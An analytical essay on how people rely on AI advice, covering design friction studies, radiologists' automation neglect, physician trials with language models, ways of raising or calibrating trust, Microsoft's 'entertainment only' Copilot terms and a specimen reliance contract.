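Friction can also keep users involved in the work, whether or not the AI makes mistakes. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) built six chatbots that added friction to every exchange. Twenty-four people wrote a paragraph of 50 to 80 words with each one. They also wrote one paragraph with an ordinary chatbot and one on their own.

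The table compares the six designs with the ordinary chatbot. Participants rated how much they felt they owned the text, from 1 to 5. Later, they tried to recall what they had written and to pick out their own sentences from similar ones.

| What the chatbot did | Rise in sense of ownership | Better recall | Better recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replied only with questions | 2.25 | Yes | Yes |
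| Required at least 20 words and replied with about half as many as the user wrote | 1.92 | Yes | No |
| Gave one sentence at a time | 1.38 | Yes | Yes |
| Hid its reply again after 15 seconds | 1.21 | Yes | No |
| Asked for the user's own attempt before replying | 1.04 | No | No |
| Showed its reply only while the user held down four keys | 1.00 | Yes | No |

All six designs increased workload. Chen and Gero suggest that effort helps when users spend it working out what to write, but distracts them when they spend it operating the interface. The two designs that improved recognition never supplied a finished paragraph. The design that had users make their own attempt first then gave them a finished paragraph, which may be why it did not clearly improve memory.

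All six also took longer on average than writing without AI, which produced the strongest sense of ownership and the best recall. For a paragraph this short, someone who wanted those benefits would have done better to write without AI. The result might differ for a longer task, where the AI saves more work. The study did not test whether friction helped people notice wrong answers, so it is evidence about involvement, not over-reliance.

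The extra time may be more worthwhile if people learn from it. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 people wrote two professional briefs with an AI. For the first brief, one group had to set goals and divide up the task before the AI wrote a draft. They took 27.8 minutes on average, compared with 16.4 for the others, and their briefs scored about 0.09 points higher on a four-point scale.

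Neither group had these extra steps for the second brief. Both groups took about 11 minutes, but people who had used the steps earlier still wrote slightly better briefs and gave the AI clearer instructions. If the effect lasted, the benefit over many briefs could justify the 11 extra minutes, but the study tested only one further brief in the same session.

### When is friction worth the trouble?

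Adding friction is justified when the errors it catches would have cost more than the time it takes and the correct answers it makes people reject. In symbols:

E × L > N × t + R × M

Here N is the number of outputs with friction, and t is the value of the extra time each one takes. E is the number of additional wrong outputs that users reject because of the friction, and L is the loss from accepting a wrong output. R is the number of additional correct outputs they reject, and M is the loss from rejecting a correct output.

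The numbers below are invented. A home cook and a pharmacist each use an AI that produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. In both cases, friction makes the user reject 20 more of the wrong outputs and 18 more of the correct ones. The cook loses 12 seconds per recipe, worth 10 cents, and the pharmacist loses 30 seconds per dose, worth 50 cents.

| | Recipe suggestions | Medicine doses |
|---|---|---|
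| Cost of accepting a wrong output | $2 | $2,000 |
| Cost of rejecting a correct output | $0.50 | $100 |
| Saved by catching 20 errors | $40 | $40,000 |
| Cost of extra time | $100 | $500 |
| Lost by rejecting 18 correct outputs | $9 | $1,800 |
| Net result | –$69 | +$37,700 |

The interface should add friction for the pharmacist but not for the cook. High stakes alone don't justify friction, however. Suppose the AI warns that a hospital patient has a dangerous infection, and that ignoring a correct warning and acting on a false one each cost $2,000. If the other figures match the pharmacist's, friction produces a net gain of only $3,500. If it made doctors reject 20 correct warnings instead of 18, it would produce a net loss of $500. When both mistakes are serious, friction is of little use if it makes people reject good and bad advice about equally.

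Buçinca and colleagues' results are close to this break-even point. Forcing changed overall accuracy by about one percentage point, so it would have been worthwhile only if accepting a bad suggestion did clearly more harm than rejecting a good one.

Targeting can make friction worthwhile even when the stakes are low. Suppose the recipe tool's confidence scores flag 150 suggestions as doubtful, including 60 of the 100 mistakes. If friction appears only on these and works at the same rates as before, it catches 12 mistakes and makes the cook reject about two good recipes. That saves $24 and costs $16. Most of the improvement comes from sparing the cook 850 pauses.

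Buçinca and colleagues similarly recommended using friction only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. The system's uncertainty or a contradiction in its answer could trigger the friction. Kim and colleagues suggest reminding users to check sources when software cannot easily detect contradictions. Designers can also make checking easier or more rewarding instead of making acceptance slower. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people rely less on bad advice when checking it is more worthwhile.

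### Who decides, and who pays

The calculation adds up everyone's losses, but an adult may reasonably object to a designer deciding how long she must think about dinner. This objection to paternalism is strongest when the user knows the risk and alone bears the consequences. It is weaker for a pharmacist, because an error would harm the patient, who has no say in how quickly the pharmacist works. A pause also interferes less than software that blocks the dose, because the pharmacist can still accept it.

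One compromise is to let people turn friction on and off. Several of Chen and Gero's participants asked for this, and OpenAI has offered it since July 2025 in ChatGPT's Study Mode, which takes users through a problem in steps instead of giving the answer. But the people who choose friction may be the ones who need it least. It therefore makes sense to leave the choice to users when only they are at risk, and to have a professional's employer set the default when other people are at risk.

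People may also get used to friction and stop thinking. If a pause comes before every output and 90% of outputs are right, nine in ten pauses are false alarms, and users will learn to ignore them. In the targeted recipe example, 40% of the flagged suggestions are wrong, so the cook has more reason to check when a pause appears. These experiments can't show how long the effect would last, because participants used each design for one session at most.

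Some people immediately find ways to meet a requirement without thinking, so it only takes up their time. When Chen and Gero required prompts of at least 20 words, one participant added strings of repeated letters and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies.

Cognitive forcing also burdens some users more than others. A chatbot that makes users hold down four keys is tiresome for most people and unusable for some people with disabilities. Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter forcing for people who enjoy mental effort less, since those people did not seem to mind it. But the same people found the meal task more demanding, and a product would have to profile users' personalities to identify them. It would be fairer to base friction on how doubtful the answer is, so that everyone who receives a doubtful answer gets the same prompt to check it.

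Companies have a reason to remove friction even when it improves users' work. In the experiment by Kewenig and colleagues, the people who wrote better briefs rated the AI as less helpful, so a company choosing between the two designs by user satisfaction would have chosen the worse one. A company could instead judge designs by the quality of the finished work, but measuring that costs more, and a competitor could still win customers with a smoother product.

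Commercial pressure can also produce too much friction. Srinivasan and Thomason note that a company selling an assistant to doctors may worry more about over-reliance, for which it might be liable, than about under-reliance. If so, it might keep warning doctors about advice that is usually right, and patients would suffer when their doctors ignored good advice.

### Prompting a check or spreading doubt

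A general warning makes people doubt a good system as much as a bad one. Under Jacovi and colleagues' causal test, this extra scepticism is as unwarranted as trust based on a polished interface.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, the study of three interventions mentioned earlier, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested how often this happens. They gave 400 people difficult law school admission questions and photographs of jars of beans to count. People answered alone, saw advice from a language model, and answered again. Half the advice on the law school questions was wrong.

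One group received advice with a reminder to verify it. A second group saw highlighting on words the model had generated with lower confidence. A third saw reasoning that implied an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the last step themselves.

On the law school questions, highlighting and implied answers helped people keep their own answers when the advice was bad. They also seemed to make people use good advice less, though this could be due to chance. No group's final accuracy differed significantly from that of a control group.

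The simple reminder did better. On the law school questions, people who saw it were more likely to use good advice and less likely to follow bad advice, but there was no such improvement with the jars. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that never changes. The result therefore doesn't justify putting a permanent warning on every chatbot.

Friction that directs people to evidence can avoid spreading general doubt. In the meal experiment, the missing ingredient was visible in the photograph, so participants who stopped to look could find the mistake. If they then rejected the suggestion, their distrust came from the AI's error. A pause helps people much less if they have nothing to check the answer against, like the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues who never learned the correct answers. Pauses were not among the methods that reduced overconfidence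 in Welsch's experiment with 917 people.

A designer should therefore be able to say what the user is supposed to look at during the pause, as in "Compare the list of ingredients with the photograph." A warning such as "AI can make mistakes" gives the user nothing specific to look at.

### Open and hidden friction

Some of these experiments slowed people down by deceiving them. In the meal experiment, participants in the waiting group saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds, although the AI was simulated. Srinivasan and Thomason showed people with low trust the message "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds, hoping that apparent effort would make them take the advice more seriously, but the message did not improve their decisions.

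Their open pause, in which people could see the advice and knew they had to wait, reduced over-reliance, which shows that friction can work without deception. But comparing the open pause with the false message is not a fair test of honesty against deception, because the pause was for people who trusted the AI too much and the message was for people who trusted it too little.

A false message would be wrong in a real product even if it worked, because it misleads users about how the system reached its answer, which is one of the things they need to know to judge it. The message would produce the same reliance on an AI whose advice was worthless, so that reliance would be unwarranted. The same applies to covert attempts to lower trust, such as making an assistant sound hesitant about a well-supported answer.

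Explanations that adapt to a user's trust are a harder case. Suppose two doctors ask an AI about the same patient. The doctor who distrusts the AI sees only reasons to accept its diagnosis, and the doctor who trusts it sees only reasons to doubt the diagnosis. Every reason may be true, but each doctor gets a selection meant to change her mind and doesn't know that her colleague gets a different one.

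Srinivasan and Thomason say that developers should tell users when a system is modelling their trust, and should never use that model to manipulate them or misrepresent what the AI believes. But telling the doctors about the modelling would not give either of them the missing reasons. The interface could show each doctor the reasons she is more likely to overlook and put the others one click away, with a note explaining the order.

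## Doctors who discount good advice: should designers ever raise trust?

Friction is meant for people who accept too much advice, but doctors sometimes accept too little. They gain little from a tool that is more accurate than they are because they discount its advice. If a designer could get them to trust the tool more, patients might benefit. This is the most serious challenge to the view that designers shouldn't try to raise trust.

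### An experiment with 227 radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. CheXpert, an AI model trained on about 224,000 X-rays, estimated the probability of each abnormality from the image alone. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw these estimates and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the same probabilities and said whether to follow up. Some read the same X-rays with and without the AI, so the researchers could compare their answers directly.

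Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The main results cover two broad findings: airspace opacity, in which something other than air fills part of the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates didn't make them more accurate on average. It did bring their estimates 18% closer to the AI's. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, brought their estimates 4% closer to the panel's.

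The average hid both gains and losses. The AI's estimates helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

Low trust, as a questionnaire would measure it, does not explain these results. The radiologists had read about the AI's performance and seen 50 examples of its output. Afterwards, only 16% thought it was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice. A designer who had only surveyed them would have concluded that they trusted the AI enough.

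### Two mistakes in weighing the AI's estimate

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The rule is easiest to apply to odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds. The researchers fitted this model:

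log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's estimate would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent. For an ideal reasoner, b and d are both 1. For the radiologists, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect.

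The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. If the same shadow influences both estimates, the radiologist counts it twice.

In the invented example below, 10% of patients have the abnormality. For the first patient, the AI has detected a detail the radiologist missed. For the second, it is responding to a faint shadow she has already taken into account.

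| | AI noticed something new | AI noticed the same shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's own estimate | 20% | 30% |
| AI's estimate | 64% | 30% |
| What the evidence supports | 80% | 30% |
| Her answer with the measured weights | 38% | 40% |
| Her answer if she gives the AI full weight | 83% | 65% |

For the first patient, the AI's estimate puts the odds of disease at 16 to 9. That is 16 times the average odds of 1 to 9, so its evidence has a strength of 16. Multiplying the radiologist's own odds of 1 to 4 by 16 gives 4 to 1, or 80%. For the second patient, the AI's 30% looks like evidence of disease because it is well above the 10% average, but it gives the radiologist no new information.

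The last row shows what could happen if a designer simply got her to trust the AI more. Her answer for the first patient would be nearly right, but her answer for the second would be much worse. Agarwal and colleagues show that seeing the AI's estimate can't worsen the decisions of someone whose only mistake is to give it too little weight, but it can if they also count the same evidence twice.

A later experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), also found automation neglect. Another later paper, Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), reanalysed the radiology data and found that radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more from the AI, a result Agarwal and colleagues cite. If doctors misjudging their own accuracy is part of the problem, a designer might help by showing them how accurate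 they have been, without trying to change how they feel about the AI.

### Giving each case to the radiologist or the AI

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should read each X-ray: the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate. They weighed the cost of mistakes against about $10 for a radiologist's time, which the AI did not reduce.

For airspace opacity, the researchers found that the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis costs enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, but mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. Many more cases would go to radiologists with AI help if radiologists correctly combined the AI's estimate with their own information.

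Dividing the work this way means nobody has to persuade the radiologists. The hospital decides when to rely on the AI and can use its own records as evidence. But the calculation treats each abnormality separately and uses a single image classifier from 2019. Radiologists might also read the remaining cases differently if they knew the AI had already taken the easy ones. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the result applies to generative AI.

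Doctors' reliance can also change with use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking, and the rejection rate alone can't show which.

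### Trials of physicians with language models

A language model can explain its answer, which might help a doctor see whether the model has noticed something new. The first well-known trial, by Goh and colleagues (2024), was disappointing. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the trial, in which 50 physicians worked on difficult written cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

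Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians had written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* later examined chat logs from two trials. Physicians who pasted in the whole case did no better than those who pasted parts of it, summarized it or asked short questions. This makes it less likely that physicians failed simply because they gave the model too little information.

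*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a later trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients' care. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case.

Trials published in 2026 found larger gains. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4 that analysed each case separately from the clinician, then listed where the two agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its analysis first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87%, not significantly different from the clinicians who used it. The trial used the same cases as the one by Goh and colleagues, and the AI alone did about as well in both trials, which suggests that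 the new procedure helped more than any improvement in the model.

The order also affected the AI's answers. When clinicians went first, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of theirs in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. It seems to have been influenced by their answers. A clinician who took its agreement as a second opinion would make the same mistake as the radiologists who counted one shadow twice.

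O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, tested Google's medical AI system, AMIE, with nine general cardiologists and the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Specialists who did not know which assessments involved AI found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. AMIE sometimes invented findings, but it often corrected itself when a cardiologist challenged it.

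Physicians still reject good advice and accept bad advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 dermatology physicians with CORA, an assistant that cites medical sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA helped them correct 110 wrong answers, but they also gave up 23 right ones. How often they switched to CORA's answer depended on whether they thought its sources supported it:

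| Physician's view of the sources | Switched when only CORA was right | Switched when only the physician was right |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 77% | 65% |
| None supports the answer | 34% | 8% |

Physicians switched answers much more often when the sources seemed to support CORA's answer, whether CORA was right or wrong. Apparent support was still evidence that CORA was right, since it was right on 93% of questions where most physicians saw support and 66% of the others. But the physicians judged the sources themselves, and some may have seen support because they already found the answer convincing.

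The largest trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients in Kenyan clinics. A language model checked clinicians' notes and issued a red alert for anything it classed as seriously wrong. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these outputs and rated 92% as safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5%. The experts considered 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 responses unjustified. In at least 521 of those, clinicians must have followed only part of the advice or none of it.

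It isn't clear that more reliance on the AI would have made patients healthier, even though this looks like the kind of harmful under-reliance that might justify raising trust. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, failure appeared less likely with the AI, but the difference could still be due to chance.

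Raising doctors' trust in AI would also carry risks. NEJM Clinician summarizes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training could consult ChatGPT. Those given advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those given error-free advice, so general training did not fully protect them.

How doctors use advice can depend on more than how reliable they think it is. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, gave 96 physicians advice from GPT-5.2 and varied what the physicians were told about who was responsible for mistakes. Physicians told that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got 49.6% of diagnoses right, compared with 59.2% in the control group, though this difference could be due to chance. Physicians under a "dynamic" arrangement got 71.7% right. With only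 24 physicians in each group, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but a hospital that sees doctors misusing good advice should check its liability rules before concluding that the interface is at fault.

### Algorithm aversion and adjustable forecasts

People may also reject a good system because they have seen it fail. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some people watch an algorithm make forecasts before choosing whether to bet on its future forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched it were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a human who made the same mistake.

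In a 2018 paper, the same researchers found that people were considerably more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and that their own forecasts improved as a result. The size of the adjustment allowed hardly affected their willingness to use the algorithm, even when the limit was severe.

Letting people adjust a forecast gives them no evidence that it is accurate. The option would probably make a bad algorithm more attractive too, and a tight limit on adjustments would then stop people from correcting its mistakes. People did better in these experiments because the researchers had given them a good algorithm.

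Designers can still legitimately offer the option because the control is useful in itself. A doctor may know something the AI doesn't, and she may reasonably want the final say. If she also learns how her adjustments turned out, she will get the evidence that the option alone doesn't provide.

### Three positions on raising trust

The strictest position is that designers should never aim at trust, only at reliability and evidence of it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued more generally in a 2013 talk that more trust is a poor goal, and that institutions should instead be trustworthy and give people simple, usable evidence that they are. On this view, a hospital would show every doctor the AI's record and accept whatever level of trust resulted.

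A more permissive position is that designers may raise trust when under-reliance is harmful. Dietvorst and colleagues come close to it, since they treat rejecting better forecasts as a serious mistake and look for ways to overcome it. Zieglmeier and Lehene (2021), in *Designing Trustworthy User Interfaces*, also defend designing for trust, but their reason is that laypeople often cannot verify how a system works, so they have to trust someone, and winning that trust sometimes requires deliberate design.

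A middle view is that designers may raise trust, but only by means that would not work if the system were unreliable. This follows from Jacovi and colleagues' causal test, and Liao and Sundar's conditions for honest cues also support it. Lee and See likewise advise designers to seek appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

### A track record on the doctor's own cases

Suppose a hospital runs an AI on 200 of a doctor's past patients whose diagnoses it has since confirmed. In this invented example, she and the AI disagreed on 40 of them:

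| | Disagreements | AI right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was confident | 25 | 23 | 2 |
| AI was uncertain | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 28 | 12 |

All three positions allow the hospital to show her this record. The record would look worse if the AI were worse, and she can use it to decide when to follow the AI as well as how often. If she follows the AI only when it is confident, she will be right on 33 of the 40, compared with 28 if she always follows it.

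The strict position and the middle one differ over how to use the record. A designer who wants to raise trust might show only the top row, just as the doctor is about to reject the AI's advice. Every number would be true, but the doctor wouldn't see where the AI does badly. The middle position must therefore also require the record to include the failures. The two positions then allow almost the same designs and differ mainly in what the designer hopes will happen.

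A selected record of an AI's performance can do harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the AI first built credibility with ten correct readings. When it later gave wrong readings, the radiologists' accuracy fell sharply. The first experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues suggest the opposite risk, that a doctor will see a few failures and reject an AI that is better than she is. Showing her own mistakes beside the AI's might help, but people in those experiments often rejected the algorithm even after seeing it outperform a person.

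### A practice period with feedback

In a practice period, a doctor diagnoses a patient, sees the AI's advice, decides whether to change her answer and then learns the correct diagnosis. Such practice passes the middle position's test if the practice cases resemble her real ones, because she would lose trust in a bad AI during practice. It is also acceptable under the strict position if its purpose is to teach her when the AI is right.

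Practice could address both of the radiologists' mistakes. A doctor who keeps learning the correct answers could find out that the AI deserves more weight, and that its agreement means little when it is based on the same evidence she used. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that training might help but did not test it. Their 50 examples offered much less practice than this, because they showed the AI's output without first asking the radiologists for a diagnosis. Experiments by Jones and colleagues outside medicine provide some support, since students' reliance reflected the assistant's accuracy only if they learned the correct answers.

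The lesson can go out of date. If a doctor practises in January and the company replaces the model in June, her trust will be based on the old model. The hospital would have to have her practise again after major updates, or at least warn her that the old results may not apply.

### Visual polish

To test polish directly, Zieglmeier and Lehene built two versions of a dashboard that let people see who had accessed their personal data. The dashboard was not an AI system, and both versions did the same job. The version meant to win trust had legible buttons, matching colours, a choice of colour scheme and a description of its functions. The other had low-contrast text and clashing colours, and it listed the "worst" users of the data where the first listed the "best".

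Twelve people tried both versions. On seven-point scales, their median answers to questions about trust and faith in the system were 1.8 points higher on average for the trust-winning version. The largest difference, 2.5 points, was for a statement about believing the system's advice without knowing for certain that it was correct. The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were so few participants and they all saw the trust-winning version first. But the direction is worrying, because participants were more willing to believe advice from a system that was no better.

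Only the permissive position allows a designer to use polish to raise trust. Its defenders could say that if a tool saves lives, it would be wrong to let doctors reject it for the sake of a principle about evidence. Opponents can reply that polish raises trust in every case. It would make the doctor in the example above more likely to follow the AI on the 15 cases where it was uncertain, even though she would do better on those by ignoring it. It would also keep raising trust if the tool got worse.

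Zieglmeier and Lehene are right that laypeople often can't verify a system. That is a reason for someone else to check it, and the interface can then show the result.

Designers still have good reasons to care about how a tool looks. Some of the changes in the experiment, such as legible text, make a product easier to use whether or not they increase trust. An unreadable screen can also put people off an accurate tool. Designers can fix problems like this without adding features that encourage unwarranted trust.

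The middle position, which requires showing failures, therefore seems the best of the three. Its hardest case is the doctor who sees a full and fair record and still rejects better advice. A hospital could then adopt an open rule that the AI decides certain cases or that a second doctor reviews certain disagreements. The doctor could object to such a rule and ask for the evidence behind it, whereas a polished interface would influence her covertly.

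### Who decides that trust is too low?

Those who say users trust a product too little usually profit when people use it more. Suppose a hospital renews an AI company's contract only if doctors often accept the AI's advice. The company then benefits when the doctor in the example follows the AI on the 15 uncertain cases, even though her patients do worse.

One of the people who ran the trial by Everett and colleagues works at Microsoft, and several who ran the AMIE trial work at Google. These ties don't make the results wrong. In both trials, the graders didn't know which answers involved AI, and both papers report harm as well as benefit. Everett and colleagues found that scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after clinicians consulted the AI.

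The conflict matters more when a study measures attitudes. Everett and colleagues also report that the share of clinicians open to using AI for complex reasoning rose from 91% to 99% after they tried it. This shows only that they became more willing to use it, though a company could present it as proof that they had been too sceptical. To show that they had relied on AI too little, someone would have to count the good advice they rejected and the bad advice they accepted.

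A radiologist who earns a fee for each X-ray may lose income if the AI reads half of them, and a hospital that pays those fees may save money. No one with such a financial stake should decide alone that doctors trust the AI too little. Someone who gains nothing from the answer should do the count, and should separate the kinds of cases where the AI does well from those where it does badly.

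## Microsoft's Copilot terms and what companies say about reliance

A company that profits when people rely on its AI may also have a legal reason to tell them not to. In its terms of use for the consumer version of Copilot, Microsoft (2025) wrote that the AI assistant "is for entertainment purposes only" and told users not to rely on it for important advice. The terms took effect on 24 October 2025, but the line spread widely only in spring 2026, when users posted it on social media.

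Microsoft told PCMag that the phrase was "legacy language" from Copilot's early days as a search companion in Bing, and that the next update would change it. ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today* confirms that similar wording goes back to 2023, when the terms described the services as "for entertainment purposes". But Microsoft's explanation is incomplete, because the company kept the entertainment description and added the word "only" when it rewrote the terms in October 2025. The same rewrite added sections on shopping and on Actions, which are tasks Copilot carries out for the user.

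Microsoft gave no date for the promised change. On 30 September 2026 it revised the Microsoft Services Agreement, a broader contract that also applies to Copilot. According to Microsoft's *Updates*, the company renamed the Copilot section and clarified which versions the agreement covers. The entertainment line is in the separate Copilot terms, which take priority when the two conflict, so the revision doesn't settle whether that line is still in force.

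### Which Copilot?

The October 2025 terms covered the Copilot apps and websites, and conversations with Copilot in other Microsoft products and other companies' apps. They excluded Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant for Microsoft's office software, unless an app or service stated otherwise. Microsoft had therefore not told businesses that the assistant they paid for was only for entertainment. Office Watch's *Microsoft Calls Copilot "Entertainment Only" While Selling It as a Productivity Tool* makes the same point but blames Microsoft for the confusion. According to Thurrott's *Are You Not Entertained?*, the company has given the name Copilot to more than 100 products and services. An accountant could ask two Copilots the same tax question without realizing that different terms apply.

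Microsoft promoted even the consumer version as more than entertainment. In the terms, it welcomes users to "your personal AI companion". In a transparency note for individual users, Microsoft says that Copilot can base answers on web pages, link to those pages and run code for complex calculations. Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that daily Copilot users had nearly tripled in a year.

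Microsoft also presents trust as a goal. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes the worldwide benefits of AI that "earns and sustains trust". In a post about Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company adds that trust "accelerates adoption". The consumer terms exclude that product, so the post doesn't contradict them, but it shows that Microsoft sees trust partly as a way to gain users.

### Disclaimers and reliance contracts

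Unlike a disclaimer such as Microsoft's, which denies all grounds for reliance, a reliance contract gives users limited grounds by specifying the tasks, the conditions, the expected performance and what happens if the system falls short. It is a contract in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, so it need not be legally binding.

The entertainment line cannot make anyone's reliance warranted, because it stays the same however well the product works. Microsoft used similar wording for a search companion in 2023 and for an assistant that could carry out tasks in 2025. A user who took the wording literally would have relied on neither, even if the second was far better. She also couldn't learn from it whether Copilot is better at converting recipe measurements than at explaining a lease.

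The terms also rule out the commitment that, on Hawley's account, trust requires. Microsoft makes "no guarantees or promises about how Copilot will operate". Someone who has read this can hardly feel betrayed when Copilot fails, but someone who has seen only the word "companion" may well expect more. Lange would argue that a company that invites dependence this way can take on duties it disclaims in its terms.

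Other companies' warnings allow more reliance. OpenAI's terms tell users not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice, and xAI's terms contain similar language. A student could follow this advice and still use a date from ChatGPT after confirming it in an encyclopedia. Microsoft's terms are inconsistent. They rule out relying on Copilot for important advice, but they also tell users to check its information before they "make decisions or act", which makes sense only if people use it for decisions.

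### A specimen contract

Here is a short reliance contract for an imaginary assistant that summarises documents. All the figures are invented.

1. Task: The assistant summarises one report, letter or set of minutes in up to 200 words.
2. Purpose: The summary helps you decide whether to read the whole document. Do not use it in place of the document when you sign an agreement, treat a patient or discipline an employee.
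3. Conditions: The document must be in English, no longer than 40 pages and not a scan. The assistant will warn you if it isn't.
4. Expected performance: In October 2026 we tested this version on 500 such documents. Of the 4,000 factual statements in its summaries, 3,920 (98%) matched the document. But 70 summaries (14%) contained a false statement, and 60 (12%) left out a point that two human readers considered essential.
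5. Checking: Each statement links to the passage it came from. Open the link before you repeat a name, date or figure. The links won't show you what the summary left out.
6. Changes: We will repeat the test before we replace the model, and publish the result here.
7. Failure: If you report an error, we will reply within ten working days. If fewer than 97% of statements match in any later test, we will tell all users and refund that month's fee.

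The fourth clause gives several figures because any one of them could mislead on its own. Each summary contains eight statements on average, so even with 98% of statements correct, one summary in seven has something false in it. The figures also don't show how many summaries have both faults, so the share with at least one could be anywhere from 14% to 26%.

The table sets the specimen beside the consumer Copilot terms.

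| Clause | Specimen contract | Copilot terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summaries of single documents | A "conversational service", with no list of tasks it does well |
| Purpose | Deciding whether to read a document | Personal use and "entertainment purposes only" |
| Conditions | English, up to 40 pages, no scans | No conditions under which answers are more reliable |
| Expected performance | Rates of false statements and omissions | No figures, and no promise that Copilot will work as intended |
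| Checking | Open the link for names, dates and figures | Check information before deciding or acting |
| Changes | A new test before each new model | Microsoft may limit or withdraw features at any time, and usually gives 30 days' notice of new terms |
| Failure | A reply, a warning to users and a refund | Users can report problems, but they use Copilot at their own risk |

Microsoft's terms and the specimen are most similar in their advice on checking. Microsoft usefully warns that answers may seem convincing but be incomplete or wrong. But its advice is the same for every answer, while the specimen lists which details to check and what the check will miss.

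They differ most on who is responsible when Copilot makes a mistake. Suppose a user asks Copilot to book a hotel for 12 June and it books 12 July. The terms make her "solely responsible" for the action and its consequences. She also agrees to cover Microsoft's losses from legal claims that arise from her use of Copilot. Consumer law in many countries limits such clauses, but few users will know which ones a court would enforce.

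The terms are much more specific about what users must not do. For example, they forbid using Copilot to identify faces, infer a person's religion or make a deepfake of someone without permission. So Microsoft can write detailed conditions for a general-purpose assistant when it needs to protect itself or other people.

The specimen wouldn't expose a company to unlimited claims, because its only financial remedy is a refund. A company could also publish the first six clauses and still refuse to pay for any losses. Legal caution may explain why Microsoft offers no warranty, but it doesn't fully explain why the terms contain no information about performance.

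Most people would not read the specimen either, so the assistant would have to show the relevant part when it applies, such as a warning when someone uploads a 60-page document. Users would also have to trust the company's test results unless someone outside the company checked them.

### How companies want their models to treat reliance

AI companies also publish documents about how their models should behave, and some of these discuss reliance more carefully than the terms of use do. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. They consider reliance acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply supply it. But if she has said she wants to improve her skills, Claude should take that into account.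 When people turn to Claude for emotional support, it should help them while caring whether they have other support in their lives.

The constitution also discusses trust in AI as a source of information. Askell and colleagues think people can reasonably trust a doctor or an encyclopedia without checking every claim, but only if the source is reliable and the trust is sensitive to its reliability. They want Claude to help create conditions in which people's trust in AI depends on whether that trust is warranted. This is very close to the causal test of Jacovi and colleagues.

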